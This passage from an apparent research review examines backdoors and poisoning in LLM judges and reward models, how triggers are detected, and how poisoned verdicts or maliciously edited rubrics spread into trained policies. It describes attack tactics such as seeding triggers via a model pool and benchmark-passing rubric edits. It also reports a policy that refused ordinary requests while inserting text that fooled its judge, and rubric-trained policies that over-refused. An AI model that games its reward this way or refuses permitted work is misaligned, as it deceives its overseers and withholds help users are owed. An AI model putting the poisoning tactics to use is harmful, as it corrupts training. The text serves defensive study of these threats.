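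Finding an unknown trigger is harder. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a method that works because poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The researchers give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue in 510 different ways. Some of the output repeats training text, including the trigger. A program collects recurring strings and tests each one for signs of a backdoor. When the trigger is present, the model's output becomes less varied and differs sharply from its usual output, and the trigger's tokens have unusually little influence on the rest of the prompt.

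The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because fragments often work. In one 270-million-parameter model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger for most of six models trained to write insecure code. The paper warns that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

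The approach also fails if the model hasn't memorised the poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of them. Their alternative starts from a clean model and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts teach the copy the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. Prompts on which the two models' internal states still differ are worth investigating.

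They tried this on eight backdoored models, two of them poisoned through preference data in Rando and colleagues' contest. On prompts with the trigger, the difference was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above its level on ordinary prompts. Related prompts often stood out too. For example, a model with a backdoor for obsessive Harry Potter fans differed on ordinary questions about Harry Potter, which would give an auditor a clue. That backdoor was difficult to hide from the method, because training the model to match the clean one cut the backdoor's success from 100% to between 13% and 48%.

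The method isn't expected to find an arbitrary trigger string from ordinary text, because the string has no related prompts. By the same reasoning, it might find *BadJudge*'s biblical-style trigger through other archaic writing but would probably miss "cf".

A generative model can also help find its own trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, describe to the model what a backdoor does and ask it to guess the trigger. They attach each guess to ten prompts and measure how often it causes the bad behaviour. That success rate, plus a bonus for short guesses, is the reward for reinforcement learning. One model, trained to obey harmful requests when the trigger SUDO was present, first guessed "fake weight loss drug", later a longer string that contained SUDO, and finally the exact word.

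Retraining a model on reversed copies of its training examples, including the poisoned ones, helped it guess the trigger for its backdoor. Across five backdoors, the overlap between the model's best guesses and the true trigger rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00, where 1 is an exact match. Developers need access to those training examples and must know what the backdoor does. The code-writing model also proposed many ordinary phrases that caused insecure code but weren't the planted trigger.

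None of these studies of generative models tested a judge.

### Which kind is easier to inspect

A scalar reward model is cheap to search. An auditor can add a candidate word to a set of answers, run each one through the model once, and see whether the rewards rise. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 100 answers, testing every single-token trigger takes 3.2 million runs. The scale of the problem grows quickly with length, as Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, point out. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and triggers of up to $S_{\max}$ tokens, the number of candidates is

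$$\sum_{S=1}^{S_{\max}} V^S$$

Two-token triggers alone add about a billion candidates to the search. The reward's gradient can guide it by showing which words in a response affect the score most. The sparse-autoencoder study used this gradient to choose which words to paraphrase.

A judge built on the same base model has the same number of possible triggers, but each test can take more computation. If the judge writes a 200-token critique before each grade, the single-token search takes about 640 million generation steps. Its output can also go wrong in more ways, because a backdoor could change the critique, the grade or both. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that methods for reconstructing triggers suit classifiers with few possible outputs better than language models with vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens.

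The judge's disadvantage is smaller than this suggests. An auditor of a chat model may not know what the backdoor does, but an attacker who poisons a judge usually wants a better grade or a win. If the judge answers immediately, the auditor can track only the probability of a 5, which takes about as little compute as reading a scalar reward. If the judge was trained to write a critique first, reading that probability without the critique changes the task and could miss a backdoor that works through the critique.

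Either search would produce false leads, because unpoisoned models have weaknesses too. In the sparse-autoencoder study, the stock phrases reversed 36.0% and 33.1% of correct HH-RLHF rankings in two strong reward models and 76.0% in a third, and nobody had planted a backdoor in any of them. A phrase that greatly changes the reward therefore doesn't prove that someone poisoned the data. The reward comes without an explanation, so the auditor has to use the internal states or the training records to work out whether the weakness was planted.

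A generative judge is in some ways easier to inspect than a scalar reward model because it writes text. The scanner and the guessing method both need a model that can write, whereas a scalar reward model can only score guesses that another model proposes. The scanner may still work less well on judges than on chat models. If a judge's training loss covers only its verdicts, the judge isn't trained to write the graded responses, so it may not reproduce a trigger hidden in one of them. Even an unpoisoned judge chooses from just a few grades, so a drop in the variety of its output is weaker evidence of poisoning. It is not yet known whether a poisoned judge's critiques would reveal the trigger.

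## When a judge's verdicts replace human preference labels

The damage from an undetected backdoor depends on how many verdicts the poisoned model gives. A human annotator labels a limited number of comparisons, while a judge labels as many as its developer can pay for, often in several datasets. Replacing people with a judge therefore lets one successful attack spread further, even if the attack is no easier to carry out.

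### Three pipelines

In the traditional pipeline, developers train a scalar reward model on human labels, then use its rewards to train the policy. They need people only for the initial set of labels, as Patel (2025) notes in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*. After that, the preference model picks the better responses.

A judge can label preference data in place of human annotators. In *Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022), a model picks the better of two sampled answers, and its choices train a preference model. For harmful outputs, people supply only a list of written principles. Developers can also skip the preference model and train the policy on the judge's labels with DPO.

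A judge can also supply the rewards itself during reinforcement learning. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents this way, using a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the researchers rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and average them by importance. The total reward is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

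With five equally important criteria, a backdoor that raised the score on one criterion from 0 to 4 would add only 0.1 to the total, while one that did the same for all five would add 0.5.

| Pipeline | Where poison can enter | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| People label pairs that train a scalar model | The annotators' labels and the text they compare | The labels the attacker supplies, then the scalar model's rewards wherever the trigger appears |
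| A judge labels pairs that train a scalar model or a policy | The judge's training data, weights or instructions | Every comparison with the trigger, in every dataset the judge labels |
| A judge gives rewards directly | The judge's training data, weights or instructions | Every answer or prompt with the trigger during the policy's training |

Direct rewards involve by far the most verdicts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on about 164,000 examples, then used those judges to train policies for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024. A 1,200-step run requires at least 1.2 million verdicts, or about 9.8 million if the batch size counts prompts with eight answers each.

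#### What developers use now

According to Lambert, AI feedback became more important in training in late 2024 and 2025, as developers tried to extend reinforcement learning to questions without a checkable answer. It has not entirely replaced human labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback, and lists crowd workers as helping through "preference selection". Its account of training gives no proportions. Crowd workers still had that role in Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, and that model's training data also included synthetic data from other models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, and its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 mentions data from users, human trainers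 and researchers.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, describes a model labelling data for its successors. Claude uses the constitution, a document about its intended values and behaviour, to produce several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Future versions of Claude can learn from these rankings, so a backdoor in one model could affect the next, although there is no public evidence that this has happened.

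### One bad annotator and one bad judge

Suppose 100 annotators each label 1,000 of a developer's 100,000 comparisons. One malicious annotator can falsify at most 1,000 labels, or 1% of the dataset. If the developer dismisses that person, the next dataset contains none of their labels.

A poisoned judge labels all 100,000 comparisons but errs only where its trigger appears. Let $N$ be the number of comparisons in a dataset, $D$ the number of datasets, $f$ the share of comparisons that contain the trigger, and $s$ the share of those in which the backdoor changes the verdict. The number of false labels is

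$$D \times N \times f \times s$$

$s$ is lower than the final attack success rate because the attacker's answer would sometimes have won anyway. For example, in the strongest 10% attack on *BadJudge*'s pairwise judge, the attacker's wins rose from 22.5% to 95.0%, so $s$ is about 73%. The table uses 75% for a strong backdoor and 25% for a weak one.

| Comparisons with the trigger | False labels, weak backdoor | False labels, strong backdoor | Strong backdoor, ten datasets |
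|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (100) | 25 | 75 | 750 |
| 1% (1,000) | 250 | 750 | 7,500 |
| 10% (10,000) | 2,500 | 7,500 | 75,000 |

In a single dataset, the judge does more damage than the annotator only if $f \times s$ exceeds 1%. This requires the trigger to appear in more than about 1.3% of comparisons with the strong backdoor, or more than 4% with the weak one. A judge with a rare trigger can therefore do less damage than one dishonest annotator, at least until the developer has used the judge on many datasets.

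The attacker may also have to poison more records than they get false labels in return. If corrupting the judge takes 1,000 poisoned records, a strong backdoor with a 1% trigger frequency produces only 750 false labels in the first dataset. The false labels can outnumber the poisoned records if the judge is reused on more datasets or the trigger is more frequent.

#### What sets the trigger's frequency

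A nonsense word is unlikely to appear in the data by chance, so an attacker who uses one as a trigger has to put it there. One way is to supply some of the answers. For example, the Tulu 3 preference data that Liu, Yu and colleagues use includes answers from a pool of language models. If a pool contains 20 models and each comparison uses two of them at random, each model appears in 10% of comparisons. An attacker who controls one model and makes it always produce the trigger would reach the bottom row of the table.

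The attacker can instead choose a feature that honest answers already contain, in which case the judge is much more dangerous than the annotator. Suppose that in 10,000 of the comparisons, the worse answer contains a numbered list and the better one does not. A malicious annotator who handles about 100 of these can flip 1% of the 10,000 labels. By the earlier formula for flipped labels, a scalar model would still prefer the better answers by a margin of about 4.6. A strongly poisoned judge flips 75% of the same labels, which changes the margin to −1.1, so the scalar model would learn to prefer the worse answers.

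#### Whether the backdoor passes on

When a trigger is rare, few correct labels contradict the false ones, but the next model still needs enough false labels to learn the rule. The SUDO attack reversed most of a scalar model's rankings with 212 conversations, the fewest tried. Judging by that result, 750 false labels would probably be enough to pass on a backdoor, but 75 might not be. The comparison is rough because every SUDO label was false, while a quarter of the judge's verdicts on triggered comparisons would still be correct.

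Larger datasets make this worse if the number of poisoned examples a model needs stays nearly constant. The number of false labels from a judge grows in proportion to the dataset, so with a million comparisons, a trigger with a frequency of 0.1% would produce 750 false labels instead of 75. A single annotator's 1,000 labels don't increase when the developer hires more people.

When the judge gives rewards directly, the trigger can also become more frequent during training. A policy that occasionally produces the trigger gets a higher reward for it, so it learns to produce the trigger more often and receives more false rewards. This feedback loop does not occur with a fixed set of labels.

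None of these calculations requires the verdicts to be in words. If a developer labeled the same pairs with a poisoned scalar reward model, its errors would spread in the same way. But a generative judge is easier to reuse. Developers can give it a new task by changing its instructions, so one judge may label many more datasets than a scalar model trained for a single purpose. An attacker could also corrupt those instructions.

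### A judge with only a prompt

If a developer prompts a model to act as a judge without training it further, there is no preference training set to poison, so the *BadJudge* attack doesn't apply directly. But the judge still has any backdoor already in its base model, and a developer who downloads that model can't check all of its training data.

It also depends heavily on its written instructions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the reward from a rubric as a weighted sum:

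$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $c_k$ is one of $K$ criteria, $s$ is the judge's score on it, and $w_k$ is its weight. Anyone who changes a weight or the wording of a criterion can change the reward for every answer without poisoning any training examples.

Sometimes another model writes the rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), stronger language models wrote a separate rubric for each question with the help of reference answers. The quality of these rubrics depended on the references, so errors in the references can also introduce errors into the rubrics. A fixed list of generic criteria would be easier to review but worked less well because it missed what particular questions required.

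#### Edits that pass the benchmark

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm an edited rubric can do when a developer checks it on a benchmark. The researchers measured how often a judge, Qwen3-14B with unchanged weights, agreed with reference labels under the original rubric and under a maliciously edited one. The edited rubric had to do at least as well as the original on validation data from one dataset, the benchmark, and was meant to do worse on another, the target. The table gives the judge's accuracy before and after the edit on 1,000 new pairs from each dataset.

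| Benchmark | Target | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, helpfulness | Real-world questions from Chatbot Arena | 72.8, 73.2 | 61.9, 52.4 |
| UltraFeedback, helpfulness | Creative writing from Chatbot Arena | 72.8, 72.1 | 59.1, 54.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | RMB | 68.6, 70.6 | 82.6, 54.7 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4, 69.1 | 69.8, 62.7 |

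The largest drops in the judge's accuracy on the target data were 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness. Both left the judge barely above chance on that data, while benchmark accuracy rose slightly. The paper's abstract gives the drops as percentages, but as a share of the original accuracy they are about 15% and 34%.

By the earlier calculation, a 27.9-point drop adds 27,900 wrong labels to every 100,000 comparisons of the same kind. An attack through the rubric produces far more wrong labels than a rare trigger would, because the rubric applies to every comparison. It is also cruder, since the attacker can't confine the damage to answers that contain a secret word.

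Ordinary rubric editing is much less harmful. When Ding and colleagues edited the rubric only to improve benchmark accuracy, target accuracy fell by 0.9 to 4.7 points in three of the four pairs and rose by 2.4 points in the fourth. The large drops therefore come mainly from deliberate selection rather than ordinary overfitting of the rubric to one benchmark.

#### Why a reviewer might approve the edit

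The edited rubrics look reasonable, and in blind comparisons two language models and human reviewers generally preferred them to the originals. One edited helpfulness rubric rewards direct answers and penalises unrequested explanation. But when a user asked how a startup founder might introduce their business at a party, the judge using this rubric chose a single introduction over the answer people had preferred, which offered several natural phrasings.

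An edited harmlessness rubric had a similar effect on the question "Do you cheat when playing games?" People preferred an answer that explained why cheating is unfair. Under the edited rubric, the judge preferred a bare denial because that answer engaged less with the question. Each criterion is defensible by itself, and the harm comes from how much weight the judge gives it.

Changing the judge doesn't solve the problem. Ding and colleagues gave the same edited rubrics to Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 without adapting them. On the RMB data, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 60.5% for Gemma and from 73.1% to 54.3% for DeepSeek. A majority vote among Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek reduced Qwen's losses by only 0.1 to 3.7 points across the four pairs, presumably because all three used the same misleading criteria.

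A second benchmark cut the largest helpfulness loss from 9.5 to 4.3 points but did not reduce the 27.9-point harmlessness loss. On the second safety benchmark, the edited rubric raised Qwen's accuracy from 86.9% to 89.2%.

#### From the rubric to the policy

To test whether the shift carries over to trained policies, the researchers had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs from each of four datasets, once under the original rubric and once under the edited one. They trained policies on each set of labels with DPO, then had DeepSeek-V3 compare the policies' answers. The next table gives the win rate of the 8-billion-parameter policy trained on the edited rubric's labels against its counterpart trained on the original rubric's labels. A rate of 50% would mean no difference.

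| Training data | Test prompts | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Target | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |

The policy trained under the edited rubric lost in every condition, even when it was trained only on benchmark data and tested on benchmark prompts, where the judge's accuracy had slightly improved. Accuracy measures how many labels are wrong, not whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose two judges each mislabel 6,000 of 20,000 pairs. If one judge's errors are scattered, they partly cancel out during training. If most of the other's errors favour the shorter answer, the policy learns to write short answers.

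Examples from the paper fit this explanation. One policy learned to give one-word answers to questions that called for a brief explanation, and another refused harmless requests. In these examples, the damage in the harmlessness experiment seems to have been excessive caution rather than dangerous advice.

DeepSeek-V3 is not a fully independent evaluator because it also rewrote the rubrics. But two separate reward models likewise preferred the policies trained under the original rubrics.

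### How an unpoisoned judge's flaws reach the policy

The experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues shows how a policy can exploit a weakness in its judge, though the experiment involves no poisoning. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the "gold-standard" judge, which graded answers from 0 to 9. With these grades, they trained smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which graded immediately while others reasoned first. They then used each judge to train policies by reinforcement learning and had the gold-standard judge grade the results.

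The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold standard and what happened to the policies trained with it. Agreement is scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard grades |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement learning | 85.10 | Failed to reach a high level |
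| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold-standard judge | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold-standard judge | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement score on a fixed test set predicted little about the policies trained with it. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that learned to score well with it while their gold-standard grades fell, and a 4B judge with lower agreement did not produce such policies. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement but had very different effects on the policies. A developer who compared the judges only by agreement could easily choose the wrong one.

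The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of the successful policies, a Llama-3.1-8B model. In every answer, the policy refused an ordinary request and added text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The gold-standard judge still gave high grades after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this tactic.

The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to that of a baseline model 89.6% of the time on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. This placed the policy, a small model, above Gemini 2.5. In a related experiment with a pairwise judge, a Llama policy scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, compared with 86.8% for OpenAI's much stronger o3.

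One explanation is that the small judges copied the gold-standard judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool the original. If so, a judge trained on a poisoned judge's written reasoning might inherit the backdoor, but no one has tested this.

In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, the policies' grades improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose quickly, which suggests that partial versions of the trick already earned a little extra reward. A rare trigger word may offer no partial reward, which is another reason a policy is less likely to discover one than a style or a natural weakness.

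### Checking one judge or many people

A single judge has advantages for a defender because the developer can save its exact version, rerun it on old comparisons, and relabel the whole dataset if something goes wrong. Having human annotators repeat thousands of decisions would cost more. In Wenbin Wu's experiment, most people didn't notice when a record misstated their choice.

Written principles are also open to inspection. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) argue that clear rules are more transparent and make violations easier to identify. They still favour good judgment over strict rules in most cases, and accept some loss of predictability and transparency. The case for auditing is therefore strongest when a judge applies narrow, explicit criteria.

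Rerunning the labels with a second judge could expose a backdoor that spot checks would miss. Suppose the trigger appears in 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons and the backdoor flips 75% of those verdicts. A reviewer who read 500 random labels would see about four flipped by the backdoor. If the judge agreed with people only 73% of the time, as Qwen3-14B did on UltraFeedback, the reviewer would also see about 135 ordinary disagreements, so the four would be hard to notice.

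The second judge would disagree with the first on about 65% of the triggered comparisons, assuming the backdoor flips verdicts whether or not the judges would otherwise agree. Over the whole dataset, disagreement would rise only from 20% to about 20.5%. But a developer who broke down the disagreement rate by word or style would see that it was much higher where the trigger appeared.

This check works only if the second judge doesn't share the flaw. Two judges with the same corrupted rubric may make the same mistakes, as the majority vote showed. A judge from the same model family could also have learned from the first one's rankings. A large group of human annotators is harder to manage, but one who joins in bad faith doesn't usually corrupt the others.

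Some influences may leave no trigger to sort the labels by. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that biased judges could pass behavioural traits to neutral models through preference labels alone, although each label only records which of two answers won. Someone reading the labels one at a time might find nothing wrong. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's scores also transmit hidden traits.

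An audit of the whole dataset has a better chance of detecting the poisoning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers selected 25,000 preference pairs from 740,000 to make a model trained on them more sycophantic or misaligned, even if a different model had guided the selection. Their detection method, SALVE, recovered written prompts that reflected the hidden trait. The researchers selected existing pairs instead of having a judge falsify labels, so SALVE's performance on a poisoned judge's output is unknown.

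Replacing a poisoned judge also doesn't repair the models already trained on its verdicts. If the developer kept the comparisons, a clean judge can relabel them, but the scalar model or policy still needs retraining. When the judge's grades serve directly as rewards, there is no labelled dataset unless the developer saved the policy's answers and their grades. Even then, correcting the grades can't show what the policy would have written if it had been trained with a clean judge, so the developer has to return to a version of the policy from before the poisoned judge was used and repeat the reinforcement learning.
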